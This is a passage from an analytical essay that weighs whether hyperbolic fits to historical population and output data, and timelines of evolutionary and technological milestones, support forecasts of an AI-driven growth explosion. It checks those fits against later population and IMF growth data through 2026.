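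This is good evidence against assuming a constant percentage rate for TFP, but it doesn't show that growth is additive over all of history. The yearly US gain more than tripled between the 1920s and 1950. Philippon's earlier work also divides the productivity frontier into three periods of linear growth, 1650 to 1830, 1830 to 1930, and 1930 to today. The additive account therefore also includes large accelerations over several centuries.

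The additive model gives no way to predict the next break. Neither model predicted the change in the 1930s, and both models' forecasts for the 1950s were too low. If AI caused a similar break, the additive model's forecasts would be too low again until enough new data had come in. Its prediction of fading growth therefore holds only if nothing changes the yearly gain.

Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that they couldn't reject a curve that bends upwards less than an exponential. They did not test a hyperbola, which bends upwards more than an exponential and so would probably have fit TFP since 1950 even worse. That counts against using Roodman's equation for productivity in rich countries, but it would not refute his fit to total world output, which covers a far longer period.

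*Rethinking the Concept of Long-Run Economic Growth* argues on theoretical grounds for a broader idea of regular growth than constant percentage growth, using the example of a research-driven economy whose population has stopped growing.

### Does the simpler model deserve a head start?

Christiano prefers Roodman's equation to a series of three exponentials partly because it has fewer free constants. A model with more constants can take more shapes, so it will probably fit well even if it is wrong. It should therefore have to fit better than a simpler model before anyone prefers it.

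Suppose a forecaster gives two models equal chances before seeing any data. The simple model has 10 versions and the flexible one has 1,000, all equally likely within their model. Each version of the simple model then starts at 5%, and each version of the flexible one at 0.05%. If only one version of each model fits the data at all well, the flexible model's version must make the data 100 times as probable as the simple model's version does for the two models to end up equally likely.

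This principle is sound, but it doesn't settle the comparison with Hanson. His CES equation has eight constants and a hyperbola has three. The difference between 1.7% and 10% would easily outweigh the usual statistical penalties for five extra constants if all 54 errors in his fit were independent. Hanson sees leftover swings that last 500 to 1,500 years, so the errors are not independent. The comparison is also biased towards exponentials if the atlas's compilers filled gaps by assuming steady percentage growth.

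Evidence from outside the output series matters too. Garfinkel gives historians' accounts and the differences between farming and industrial economies at least as much weight as simplicity. He also warns that when something has recently begun to grow faster, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but he suspects that the change more often turns out to be a one-off. This is plausible, but he doesn't support it with a count of cases.

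Christiano finds the historians' accounts less persuasive. He thinks people take the three exponentials seriously mainly because of a folk sense that farming and industry were revolutions, which he considers the same kind of guesswork as the population data Garfinkel rejects. He also thinks a long list of differences between the two economies makes a sudden break less likely, unless something made the differences all arise together. Garfinkel replies that they do seem to have arisen within the same few centuries, and that some probably caused others.

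World growth after 1500 is a problem for the three exponentials because the growth rate rose over several centuries instead of jumping from one constant rate to another. Garfinkel answers that a phase transition need not be that abrupt, especially while new methods are spreading from country to country. That is reasonable, but it makes his account harder to test, because almost any rise in growth between 1500 and 1950 would fit it.

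The two men also disagree less about the future than this argument suggests. Christiano concludes "maybe, maybe not" from the historical record, and he says that losing every disputed point would not clearly change that conclusion. He uses the record mainly to reject the assumption that the future will resemble the recent past.

### What would count as a good fit?

Roodman's first criticism was that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B = 1. Roodman pointed out that any B above zero leads to a singularity, so rejecting B = 1 does not rule out a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that B > 0 was the more important hypothesis.

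When he starts his population regression in 10,000 BCE and adds observations one at a time, B is not clearly above zero until about 1750. If he gives longer intervals more weight, B is clearly positive for most of the period, but that result depends mostly on the single observation covering 10,000 to 5000 BCE.

Roodman is right about which value matters, but B can be positive over the whole record whether growth followed a hyperbola or rose in a single step. For example, growth could be 0.05% a year while output is around 1, then jump permanently to 2% by the time output reaches 40. Growth and output have both risen fortyfold, so a line through these two observations gives B = 1. The fitted equation then predicts infinite output within 50 years of the second observation, although growth never rises above 2%. Garfinkel makes the same point with an example in which growth is zero before 1700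 and 2% afterwards.

Roodman's more general criticism is that few people in this debate say what kind of error would count against their model. Any curve fits any data perfectly if an error term absorbs the differences. To make a model testable, the modeller has to specify how the errors should behave, for example that one error should not predict the next. If someone fits an S-curve that levels off in 1950 while the real population keeps rising, every later error will be positive, which shows that the curve is wrong.

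What a close fit means also depends on how a model handles errors. Hanson measures how far output lies from a smooth curve at each date. After a plague, output may stay below that curve for centuries, which Hanson's method treats as a series of errors. In Roodman's model, the plague is a single shock, and the economy grows on from its new level. A hyperbola can therefore fit poorly in Hanson's comparison and still describe a history with large shocks reasonably well.

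Garfinkel accepted this criticism too. He said that an estimate of B significantly below 0.5 would count against hyperbolic growth if it used accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and treated chance plausibly. His own rough range for B, −0.2 to 0.5, is borderline.

Roodman's demand is fair, and meeting it let him find problems with his own model. The additive model has had a harder test, since Jones and colleagues judged it by its probabilistic forecasts. Even so, they deliberately adjusted their weights more slowly, because the usual assumptions about errors can make a comparison look more conclusive than it is.

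In the same comments, Roodman concedes that growth may accelerate in episodes, and he gives significant weight to the possibility that all such episodes are in the past. He chose the smooth model partly to test whether the apparent revolutions could be random noise around a steady trend, and within his model they could not. He still objects that he has seen no simple theory in which the present state of an economy generates such episodes. Garfinkel points to several formal models of an industrial transition, for example one in which industry overtakes farming once technology is advanced enough, but these models explain only a single transition and not a regular series.

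Roodman also argues that even a tiny weight on the hyperbolic model matters, because the model makes the average of all possible future outputs infinite. That average stays infinite when the model is mixed with a conventional forecast, however little weight it gets. But a forecaster who gives the model 1% of the weight, and thinks the alternatives rule out explosive growth, should put the probability of an explosion at about 1%.

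### How far the curves diverge by 2100

World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. The table compares four curves that match output in both years, with output in 2019 set to 1. The hyperbola has B = 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate.

| Curve | Output in mid-2009 | Growth in 2019 | Growth in 2100 | Output in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 0.75 | 2.6% | 0.8% | 3.1 |
| Exponential | 0.71 | 3.6% | 3.6% | 19 |
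| Growth rate doubles every 33 years | 0.68 | 4.4% | 24% | about 13,000 |
| Hyperbolic | 0.69 | 4.4% | none | infinite in 2065 |

Between 2000 and 2019, the curves are never more than about 10% apart. By 2100, output has tripled on the additive curve and risen about 13,000-fold on the third curve, while the hyperbola becomes infinite in 2065. Two decades of output data, with a financial crisis in the middle, are not enough to choose between them.

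A longer record narrows the choice of curve. Traced backwards, the additive curve reaches zero in 1981, and the exponential curve makes output far too small in earlier centuries. Both need at least one past break to match history, while the two accelerating curves can allow for slower past growth without one. By Christiano's argument about simplicity, this is an advantage. But economic history independently supports the breaks, and once a forecaster allows them, the ancient figures no longer determine which curve to follow after 2019.

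The choice between accelerating curves matters too. Roodman notes that the demographer Ronald Lee built a model in 1988 from the same main ingredients that Kremer later used. In Lee's version, growth can keep accelerating, but output never becomes infinite. Kremer changed the form of the equations, which made a singularity possible again. So even the theory that more people produce more ideas doesn't imply a particular explosion date without also choosing its mathematical form.

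The data rule out constant growth over the past twelve thousand years and show that growth can rise enormously. Within the hyperbolic model, the choice of data moves the predicted explosion date by a few decades. But whether a model predicts an explosion at all depends mainly on its equation. Roodman's equation makes an explosion almost certain, so the probability of an explosion that a forecaster takes from it is roughly the probability that the equation is right.

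## Do timelines of inventions and evolutionary milestones add separate support?

A second kind of historical fit uses a list of major events, such as the origin of life, the first stone tools, writing and the computer, instead of population or output figures, and measures the gaps between them. On most such lists the gaps shrink from billions of years to a few decades. If each gap is shorter than the last by the same factor, the gaps add up to a finite time. For example, gaps of 100 years, 50, 25 and so on never total more than 200 years. A forecaster can therefore extrapolate the list to a date by which infinitely many events would have happened.

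### The lists and their dates

The American inventor Ray Kurzweil made these charts famous in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. One chart, *Countdown to Singularity*, plots each event's age against the time to the next event. A second combines lists from reference works, a museum and individual scientists, and a third shows a single series of "canonical milestones". That series and most of the combined lists come from the forecaster Theodore Modis, who thinks the acceleration is ending.

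In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) collected 302 dates from thirteen lists, after critics said that his first choice of 20 events from a brainstorming session with colleagues might be biased. The lists included the astronomer Carl Sagan's "Cosmic Calendar", an *Encyclopaedia Britannica* chronology, one that the biochemist Paul Boyer supplied on request, and one that Modis compiled himself. He grouped the dates into clusters and took the peak of each as a canonical milestone, which gave him 28.

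To measure complexity, Modis defined an event's importance as the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next event, and then assumed that all the milestones were equally important. Under that assumption, the complexity an event adds is a constant divided by the gap that follows it. The gap is 45 years for the milestone of about 1950 (DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy) and two billion years for the origin of life. The formula therefore implies that the 1950 milestone added about 44 million times as much complexity as the origin of life, although the method includes no test of this result.

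Modis then fitted two curves to these values, using each milestone's number in the sequence instead of its date. On the exponential curve, gaps roughly halve each time and all future milestones arrive by 2026. On the logistic curve, which rises, peaks and falls, change was fastest around 1990 and the next milestones come in about 2038, 2083 and 2152. He reports confidence levels of 70% for the logistic and 30% for the exponential. Each level is the chance of a misfit at least as large as the one observed if that curve were correct, not the probability that the curve is right. The test therefore rejects neither curve. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* likewise notes that the same data could be half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

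The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled a separate series of 20 "phase transitions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He assumed that each phase was shorter than the one before by a constant factor, estimated the factor at 2.67, and found that the series converged on 2004.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted one equation to both series. He converted each gap into a rate, so that a gap of 100 years counts as 0.01 events a year, and fitted

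events per year = C / (t* − t)^β

where t is the date and t* the explosion date. If β is 1, this is the hyperbola that von Foerster and his colleagues had fitted to population. Kurzweil calls the pattern exponential, but Korotayev shows that an exponential curve in calendar time fits the milestones badly. He reports R², the share of the variation that the curve accounts for.

| Series | Curve | Date | Reported fit |
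|---|---|---|---|
| Modis | Exponential in milestone number | All future events by 2026 | 30% confidence |
| Modis | Logistic in milestone number | Fastest change about 1990 | 70% confidence |
| Panov | Phases shrink by a constant factor | 2004 | not given |
| Modis, as Kurzweil used it | Hyperbola (C = 2.05, β = 1.003) | 2029 | R² = 0.9989 |
| Panov | Hyperbola (C = 1.89, β = 1.01) | 2027 | R² = 0.9991 |

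Korotayev thinks the date marks a turning point, rather than an explosion, after which change slows down as population growth did. He thinks this slowdown has already begun. So two of the main authors who trust these series take them as a sign of deceleration.

### How a list can accelerate when history does not

People know more about the recent past and divide it more finely. A modern list may give separate entries to the steam engine, electricity and the computer, but cover hundreds of thousands of years of improvements in stone tools with one. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this problem about his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He divided 40,000 years of history into intervals, each half as long as the one before, that converge on 2040. He suggested that this pattern might only reflect how people and history books allocate memory, with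 the same amount of space for each interval even though the earlier ones are longer.

Imagine a world in which an equally important event happens every ten years, without any acceleration. A list-maker names two events for each tenfold span of time before the present. Between a million and 100,000 years ago there were 90,000 events, and she names two of them. Between 100 and ten years ago there were nine, and she again names two. Her list, with round dates, looks like this:

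| Years before present | Years to next event on the list | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 700,000 | 70% |
| 300,000 | 200,000 | 67% |
| 100,000 | 70,000 | 70% |
| 30,000 | 20,000 | 67% |
| 10,000 | 7,000 | 70% |
| 3,000 | 2,000 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| 300 | 200 | 67% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% |

Events on the list seem to have become 10,000 times as frequent. Whenever the age of the events falls by a factor of ten, so does the gap between them, so the points lie along a straight line with a slope of 1 on logarithmic axes (R² above 0.999). If the trend is extended forwards, the gaps shrink to nothing at the moment the list was drawn up.

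The example also reproduces Korotayev's equation. If each event is r times as old as the next, the gap after an event of age x is x × (1 − 1/r), and therefore

events per year = (r / (r − 1)) / x

This is Korotayev's hyperbola with β equal to exactly 1. If r is 2, C is 2. A list-maker who spreads events evenly over a logarithmic timescale would produce a β of 1 even in a world with no acceleration, though Korotayev found it especially impressive that β was so close to 1 in both series.

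Modis's procedure pushes his series in this direction. He sorted the dates into time buckets that widen towards the past, and chose their widths so that each would hold one cluster. Except at the end, every event in the resulting series is between 1.5 and four times as old as the next. Modis also suspected a related problem in Sagan's list, which compresses the history of the universe into one calendar year. Sagan seems to have filled in the calendar day by day and then second by second. One day represents about 41 million years, and his events from the first worms to the first flowers come roughly 40 million years apart. One second represents about 475 years, and his events since the first dynasties come 400 to 500 years apart.

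Innovation very likely accelerated, given the growth in population and output since 1500. But a list of important events would look much the same if it hadn't, so the list is hardly evidence either way.

### Why the fit is so close

A fit on these axes can easily reach an R² of 0.999 without being extraordinarily precise. The gap after an event can't be longer than the time from that event to the present, so a billion-year gap can follow an event four billion years old but not one 50 years old. Large ages therefore tend to go with large gaps on any list that includes both very old and recent events. In Korotayev's fit to the Modis series, the ages range over about eight powers of ten, and R² compares the errors with that range. Randomly doubling half the gaps and halving the rest would still leave R² at about 0.98.

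The close fit also gives little reason to trust the explosion date. Moving the date by 30 years changes the time remaining from the year 1 by less than 2%, and from the origin of life by a negligible amount, so only the most recent gaps can determine it. With C equal to 2, the equation implies that each gap lasts half the time remaining at its start, so each gap implies its own date. The gap from 1950 to 1995 gives 2040, and the one from 1900 to 1950 gives 2000. The gap between Greek democracy and the fall of Rome, in Modis's dating, gives about 1557. The gap that starts 430 million years ago gives a date ten million years in the future.

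The date of 2029 thus depends on a handful of modern events, and Modis chose nearly all of the 20th-century ones himself. Of his other twelve lists, only Sagan's reached that century. The method also matters, since Panov's data give 2004 with his calculation and 2027 with Korotayev's.

### Do separate lists corroborate each other?

Modis argues that combining thirteen lists greatly reduces the uncertainty. It would if their errors were independent, but the lists summarise much the same textbook geology and archaeology. For example, several put the first dinosaurs about 230 million years ago and the mass extinction that ended them about 65 million years ago. Agreement on those dates doesn't confirm that these events are equally important, or that nothing comparable happened in the long gaps before them. Averaging the lists also won't remove a bias towards recent events if every list shares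 it.

Some sources that seem to add separate support repeat earlier work. Kurzweil's canonical milestones come from Modis, and Kurzweil's combined chart includes both Modis's list and the twelve lists that influenced it. Korotayev presented his fit to the Modis series in *The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (2017) and republished the re-analysis in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025).

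Defenders have a better case with Panov's timeline. Korotayev reports that Modis in Geneva and Panov in Moscow worked without knowing of each other, and that Panov read Modis's article only in 2018. Their reference lists have no source in common, and 18 of Panov's 30 sources were Russian works. Korotayev used the Russian version of Panov's paper because a later English version cited *Britannica*, which Modis had also used. Their choices of milestones also differ considerably. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten and Panov lists seven, often with different names and dates. Korotayev seriously doubted how both had selected and dated events, and says he began to take the timelines seriously only when the equations fitted to them turned out almost identical.

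This rules out copying, but both men may still have remembered recent history in more detail, which would make both lists accelerate towards the present. Since they worked within a few years of each other, their explosion dates should be close as well. Korotayev himself attributes much of the agreement on the date to coincidence.

The agreement is also narrower than some defenders suggest. Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, cites independent calculations by Australian, Russian and American researchers that point to the middle of this century. Korotayev found that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, had calculated no such date. Kurzweil, the American, had not formally extrapolated the milestones, and Panov, the Russian, had calculated a date of 2004.

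Lists from different periods would be a better test than lists from different countries. If the acceleration is real, a list from 1800 and a list from 2000 should point to roughly the same explosion date. If it comes from the list-makers' perspective, the later list should give a later date. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the journalist Kevin Drum accepted Kurzweil's trends in computing but disputed the milestone chart. When he extended it to his own day, the singularity appeared to be happening already. Kevin Kelly discusses Drum's chart on his website, The Technium, and adds that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same graph in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was due then.

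Kelly is right only if Franklin had made his own list, with more 18th-century events than a modern author would include. If Modis's list is cut off at 1800, it ends with a gap of 314 years, which doesn't look like an imminent explosion. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who could have picked printing (1444), Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and predicted that history would converge around 1540. Real evidence of this kind is scarce. Henry Adams tried such a calculation in 1909, using human history alone. Korotayev reports that one version of Adams's calculation gave 1921, which fits a bias toward recent events, and another gave 2025, which fits a real acceleration.

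Another reply is that the compilers chose their events before anyone fitted this curve. Korotayev stresses that neither Modis nor Panov had tried his equation on their lists. Many of Panov's transitions are also standard boundaries that geologists and archaeologists had drawn for other purposes, such as the start of the Mesozoic era. This is a good answer to the charge that someone picked events to fit a hyperbola, but the standard boundaries also get closer together towards the present, partly because younger rocks and remains are better preserved. And no single criterion covers Panov's whole list, which includes both the appearance of complex cells and the end of the Cold War. A convincing criterion would have to measure an event's size by something other than the gap after it.

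### What the milestones measure

In principle, a milestone series could measure how often major innovations occur, which population and output figures show only indirectly. None of these studies does so, because they assume the events are equal in size instead of measuring their size. *The Cybernetic Revolution and Singularity* says that few well-grounded studies describe technological development systematically, and cites a dispute between Modis and the physicist Jonathan Huebner over whether worldwide innovation may be declining.

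Korotayev argues that the milestones and population are two aspects of one process. He cites calculations by Alexey Fomin in which population grew by a similar factor, about 2.5 to 2.8, between successive human-era transitions in Panov's series. But on von Foerster's curve, population doubles whenever the time left before the curve goes to infinity halves. Events spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale of that remaining time will therefore be separated by equal multiples of population, whether or not they were related to its growth.

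The milestone series reach back billions of years before there were people, much further than economic data, but that range is little help to an AI forecaster. If one curve did run from the first cells to the computer, its cause could not be the ideas feedback loop, which needs people. The best pre-human evidence comes from fossils rather than milestone lists. *Modeling of Biological and Social Phases of Big History* uses fossil data to argue that biodiversity grew hyperbolically, and explains this by feedback between the number of species and the complexity of their communities. Fossil counts are real measurements, but they are biased towards younger rocks and concern a different mechanism from the one that AI might restart.

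Recent milestone lists include AI in their data. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Modis counts AI as the latest of 14 milestones since the domestication of fire, about as important as the internet, and expects the next one around 2050 to 2052. His *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (2026) also covers milestones from fire to AI, and both papers predict a slowdown. Anyone who thinks AI is far more important than the internet would have to reject his assumption of equal importance and draw a different curve.

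## How well have the fits predicted what came afterwards?

Anyone fitting a curve to past data can choose an equation that matches what they already know happened. Nobody in 1960 could choose one to match the population of 2026, because they didn't know what it would be. Predictions of later data therefore leave the least room for hindsight, and several can now be checked.

### World population since 1960

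*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) predicted that the world's population would become infinite on 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and about 8.3 billion people are alive. *World population* (Statistics Times, 2026), which uses United Nations projections, puts population growth this year at 0.83%.

Since an infinite population was never possible, the years before the date make a fairer test. With T for the number of years left until late 2026, the 1960 fit gives

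population = 179 billion / T^0.99

growth rate = 0.99 / T

The table compares these formulas with UN figures for the middle of each year.

| Year | Population, 1960 formula | Actual population | Growth, 1960 formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 billion | 3.2 billion | 1.6% | over 2% |
| 1994 | 5.7 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.1% | about 1.5% |
| 2000 | 7.0 billion | 6.2 billion | 3.8% | about 1.2% |
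| 2020 | 29 billion | 7.9 billion | 16% | under 1% |
| 2026 | 480 billion | 8.3 billion | 270% | 0.83% |

For the first three decades, population was slightly above the formula's predictions. Ortiz-Ospina (2026), in *Global population growth peaked six decades ago*, dates the peak in growth to 1963. Growth then fell, while the formula predicted that it would rise. Because population had been above the predictions, the two totals still agreed to within about 1% in 1994, though actual growth was by then only half what the formula predicted. Checking only the totals would therefore have hidden the failure for years. A plot of newer data in *End of the world in 2026?* shows population leaving the curve around 2000, nearly four decades after growth peaked.

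The prediction is too high even allowing for the margin of error. Moving the explosion to 2032, the latest date within that margin, and keeping the other constants the same still gives about 31 billion people today.

Von Foerster and his colleagues were confident partly because the date seemed to have become easier to predict. By their calculation, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. In 1960 they put their own error at about ten years, because they had to extend two thousand years of data by only 4%. But nearly all the growth on a hyperbola comes at the end, so the population had to go from three billion to infinity in that last 4%.

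The prediction also held only if the old pattern continued, and its authors wanted people to break that pattern by having fewer children, so one can fairly call it a warning rather than a forecast. But the formula gave no way to judge whether the pattern would continue.

Later population models have also overestimated growth. Kremer's regression, which used data up to 1990, implies population growth of about 4.3% a year today, though he expected the relationship to break down as incomes rose. Roodman's population fit implied a gradual rise from about 1.2% in 2019, but growth has fallen to about a third below that level. The United Nations (2024) expects the population to peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then shrink slightly.

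*End of the world in 2026?* suggests a hyperbola with a later explosion, around 2100, and an exponent of 1.17 instead of 0.99, which it describes as a reasonably good fit. Like the original, this curve already overestimates growth, implying a rate of about 1.6% in 2026, almost twice the actual rate.

### Predicting each observation from earlier ones

Output is a more important test for AI forecasting, and Roodman tested his own model on it. He first checked the model against the data he had fitted it to. That shows whether the model can describe history, but it lets later events influence the "predictions" of earlier ones. So he repeated the check, fitting the model only to the figures before each date. He simulated 10,000 histories up to that date and recorded the percentile at which actual output fell among them. The 95th percentile means that actual output was higher than in 95% of the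 simulations.

If the model is right, these readings should be spread evenly between 0 and 100 and show no pattern over time. But output was surprisingly high during the first century of the Industrial Revolution and has been surprisingly low since 1960. The fitting often failed for the earliest dates because there were too few figures, and it became stable only around 1500. The test therefore covers only about five centuries of the twelve thousand years of data.

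The test is also fairly forgiving. Each prediction starts from the latest actual level of output, so earlier misses don't accumulate. A forecaster using the model in 1960 to predict output in 2019 would not have had the actual levels from the years in between.

In the version fitted to all the data, the seven readings from 1960 to 2019 (one per decade, plus 2019) fall steadily. If they were independent, as they should be under the model, the chance of strictly descending order would be 1 in 5,040. This figure somewhat exaggerates the evidence, because Roodman noticed the pattern after plotting the readings. But a steady fall is what we would expect if growth had stopped accelerating and the model didn't include the change.

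Roodman's formal tests are less clear. The readings from annual data fail the tests for even spread and independence. With one figure per decade, the readings pass the test for even spread, but Roodman warns that this may be only because a smaller sample makes a bad fit harder to detect.

The predicted date of the explosion has also moved later as new data came in. When Roodman ended his preferred series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031, but with data up to 2019 it was 2047. The explosion was therefore 31 years away in 2000 and 28 years away in 2019. On De Long's output figures, also ending in 2000, the median was 2022.

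Missing a median date is not a serious failure in itself, because the model gives even odds that the explosion comes later. Growth before the date is a better test. Without random shocks, the De Long fit implies growth of nearly 9% a year in 2000 and about 16% in 2010. Output would have risen nearly fiftyfold between 2000 and 2019, whereas actual output doubled.

### Why the fitted curve starts too fast

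Davidson traced much of the problem to the mismatch at the end of Roodman's series, where the model predicts growth of about 7% a year, twice the actual rate. The model bases its predictions on the *level* of output and does not separately account for how fast output has recently grown. Output in 2020 was far above its 20th-century average, so the model predicted faster growth than in the 20th century.

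Davidson's calculation starts from the rule that the growth rate doubles each time output grows by a factor of about 3.5. This follows from the scale effect, because 3.5 to the power 0.55 is roughly 2. Growth in the richest countries has recently been about 2%. Going from 2% to 7% takes 1.8 doublings, and another 1.8 lead to 24%, which is within the range that defines transformative AI. The model starts at 7%, so it starts about halfway to that range, measured in doublings.

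It also skips the slower half. An economy that grows 2% a year needs decades for output to rise 3.5 times, while one that grows 14% a year needs less than a decade even if growth doesn't speed up on the way. Without random shocks, the time the hyperbolic equation takes to reach 30% growth is

years to 30% growth = (1 / g − 1 / 0.30) / B

where g is growth at the start. The table uses B = 0.55 and compares the results with Davidson's medians, which come from simulations that include shocks.

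| Growth in 2020 | Time for growth to double | Year growth reaches 30%, no shocks | Davidson's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 13 years | 2040 | 2043 |
| 3.5% | 26 years | 2066 | about 2075 |
| 2% | 45 years | 2105 | 2110 or later |

Starting at 3.5% growth adds 26 years to the simple calculation, because growth first has to double to 7%, and starting at 2% adds 65 years. Davidson tried two ways of forcing the model to start at 2%. Scaling down its growth at every moment by the same proportion gave a date of 2110. The other method, which depends on an arbitrary choice of timescale, gave dates from 2120 to 2140.

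Davidson would give the adjusted versions more weight than the original in a forecast for the next few decades, but he doesn't claim that the adjustments improve the model. They overcorrect if recent growth has been unusually slow, for instance.

The 3.5% version is the fairer comparison, because Roodman fitted his model to world output, which was growing at about that rate. The 2% version makes sense for someone who expects growth to fall to the rate of the richest countries once poorer ones have caught up. Either starting point moves Roodman's explosion date by much more than its eight-year standard error. Both versions still assume that growth will start to accelerate again immediately.

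### World growth from 2020 to 2026

There are now seven more years of data to compare with these curves. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes two measures of world growth, one adjusted for price differences between countries (*purchasing power parity*) and one based on market exchange rates. The first is closer to the output measure in Roodman's series. In the table, the figures for 2020 to 2024 come from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), and those for 2025 and 2026 come from its October outlook, as reported in the Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The last two columns come from the hyperbolic equation without shocks.

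| Year | Actual world growth | Hyperbola starting at 7% | Hyperbola starting at 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | −2.7% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| 2021 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 3.6% |
| 2022 | 3.8% | 7.6% | 3.6% |
| 2023 | 3.3% | 7.9% | 3.7% |
| 2024 | 3.4% | 8.3% | 3.8% |
| 2025 | 3.5% | 8.7% | 3.9% |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1% | 9.1% | 4.0% |

Actual output rises by about 23% over the seven years. The curve that starts at 7% growth gives a rise of about 75%, the one that starts at 3.5% gives 30%, and one that starts at 2% gives 16%. The actual rise therefore lies between Davidson's two adjusted versions.

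The pandemic makes this a noisy test, and Roodman's model allows for such shocks. But growth has averaged 3.3% a year since 2023, the same as in 2008 to 2017. At market exchange rates, it was 2.9% in 2025, and the IMF's April forecast for 2026 was 2.6%. Neither measure shows growth picking up, and the IMF doesn't expect it to soon. In April, it projected growth of 3.1% for 2031.

AI has had some visible effect on these figures. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) says demand for AI is lifting growth in countries that supply the technology. Taiwan's economy, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, grew 8.7% in 2025, up from 5.3% the year before. In October, IMF managing director Kristalina Georgieva called investment in AI infrastructure a key factor keeping world growth near 3%, according to KBC's *IMF raises 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1%*. World growth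 might well have been lower without that investment, since the war in the Middle East had pushed oil above $100 a barrel.

The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects as of mid-2026* (2026) is more pessimistic, forecasting growth of 2.5% for 2026. It describes AI-driven trade and investment as only a partial support. Both organisations say AI spending is helping some economies while the energy shock holds back others.

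So far, this is mainly an effect of building AI. A new data centre adds to output when a company pays for it, whether or not the AI it runs ever makes anyone more productive. For AI to restart the ideas feedback loop, its use would have to raise output and research enough to fund still more AI. World growth figures don't show whether that is happening or whether this is an ordinary investment boom, and they show no overall acceleration.

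The IMF's scenarios for AI also come nowhere near 30% growth a year. According to the Khaleej Times, faster adoption and investment could make world output 0.6% higher by 2029. If the expected productivity gains don't appear and financial markets fall sharply, output could be 1.1% lower by 2028. However, the forecast covers only three years, so it may end before larger effects appear.

### Looking for early signs

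In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus asked what modern economic data should look like if computers and AI were leading towards an explosion of growth. His tests rely mostly on US data from recent decades and use no ancient population figures.

On the production side, whether productivity growth speeds up depends on how easily information technology can replace other inputs, especially labour. If it can replace them well enough, firms will use more of it as it gets cheaper. Capital will then take a rising share of national income, information technology will become a larger part of that capital, and growth will speed up.

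Nordhaus also looked at what people buy. If computing becomes ten times cheaper and people buy twenty times as much, they spend twice as much on it, and this fast-improving sector becomes a larger part of the economy. If they buy only five times as much, their spending halves. Industries with slower productivity growth, such as education and personal care, then make up more of the economy and hold back overall growth.

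Most of the tests came out negative, and Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of total capital had both risen, but too slowly to suggest an explosion soon. Productivity growth had not accelerated. More recently, Callum Jones and colleagues studied US productivity data running to 2022, which favour a model in which percentage growth slowly declines.

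These tests are for signs of the proposed mechanism, so they are more informative about AI than the total growth rate is. They work best if change is gradual. If AI could replace workers only after reaching some threshold, capital's share of income might barely move until then. Nordhaus's data also end before the present investment boom. His results are therefore evidence against the view that a growth explosion was already building in the late 20th century, but weaker evidence about what newer AI systems could do.

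### What the defences cost

Roodman suggests that the steady growth of the past century may be a temporary deviation from a much longer acceleration. He argues that economists have no explanation for steady growth at the frontier that is as simple as the one for acceleration. Population growth is a natural candidate, but in the United States it fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s without a matching fall in the growth of output per person. He therefore finds it hard to rule out a return to acceleration.

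In the hyperbolic equation, the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, not the date, so a century can matter even in a history of twelve thousand years. World output has grown roughly ninefold since 1960. The equation implies that the growth rate doubles with each 3.5-fold rise in output, so it should have doubled nearly twice in that time. Instead it has fallen from nearly 5% a year to a little over 3%, which is a large deviation by the equation's own measure.

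Accepting a century-long deviation also means changing the model. Roodman calculates his dates and margins of error by assuming that shocks to growth are independent from one moment to the next. If something can hold growth below the curve for a hundred years, those margins are too narrow and the date when growth returns to the curve is unknown. Roodman says that the same century of steady growth could be a transition to slower growth. Under this defence, a future explosion is still possible, but most of the reason to expect one this century is gone.

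Another defence is that official statistics miss much of the benefit of new products. Statisticians have no obvious way to compare the price of a smartphone with its price before it was invented, and many online services are free. If they undercount such gains, true growth may be closer to the curve than measured growth is.

But to raise 3% to 7%, statisticians would have to miss four percentage points of growth every year, and after twenty years true output would be more than twice the official figure. De Long's generous allowance for new goods adds only about 0.7 points a year. Davidson's impression is that economists' estimates of what people would pay for free services such as email and social media are also far too small to close the gap. He adds that statisticians had the same difficulty measuring new goods in the 18th and 19th centuries. Correcting the whole record might therefore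 raise past growth as much as recent growth, which would not restore the acceleration.

Measurement error can't explain the failed population forecast either. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) estimates 8.2 billion people for July 2026, within about 1% of the UN figure. And if modern output statistics are too poor to test the model, then a fit that relies on estimates of output in 5000 BCE deserves even less trust.

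The last defence is that Roodman's model doesn't predict a precise date. Its 80% range for the first year of 30% growth starts in 2034, eight years from now, so the fact that output hasn't exploded yet doesn't show that the model has failed. But the model also implies how fast output should grow in the meantime, and forecasters can check that every year.

Suppose a forecaster gives even odds to a hyperbolic model and a steady-growth model. She thinks a decade as slow as the last one had a 10% chance under the first and a 50% chance under the second. Seeing that decade should lower her probability for the hyperbolic model from 50% to about 17%. A second such decade, if independent of the first, would lower it to about 4%.

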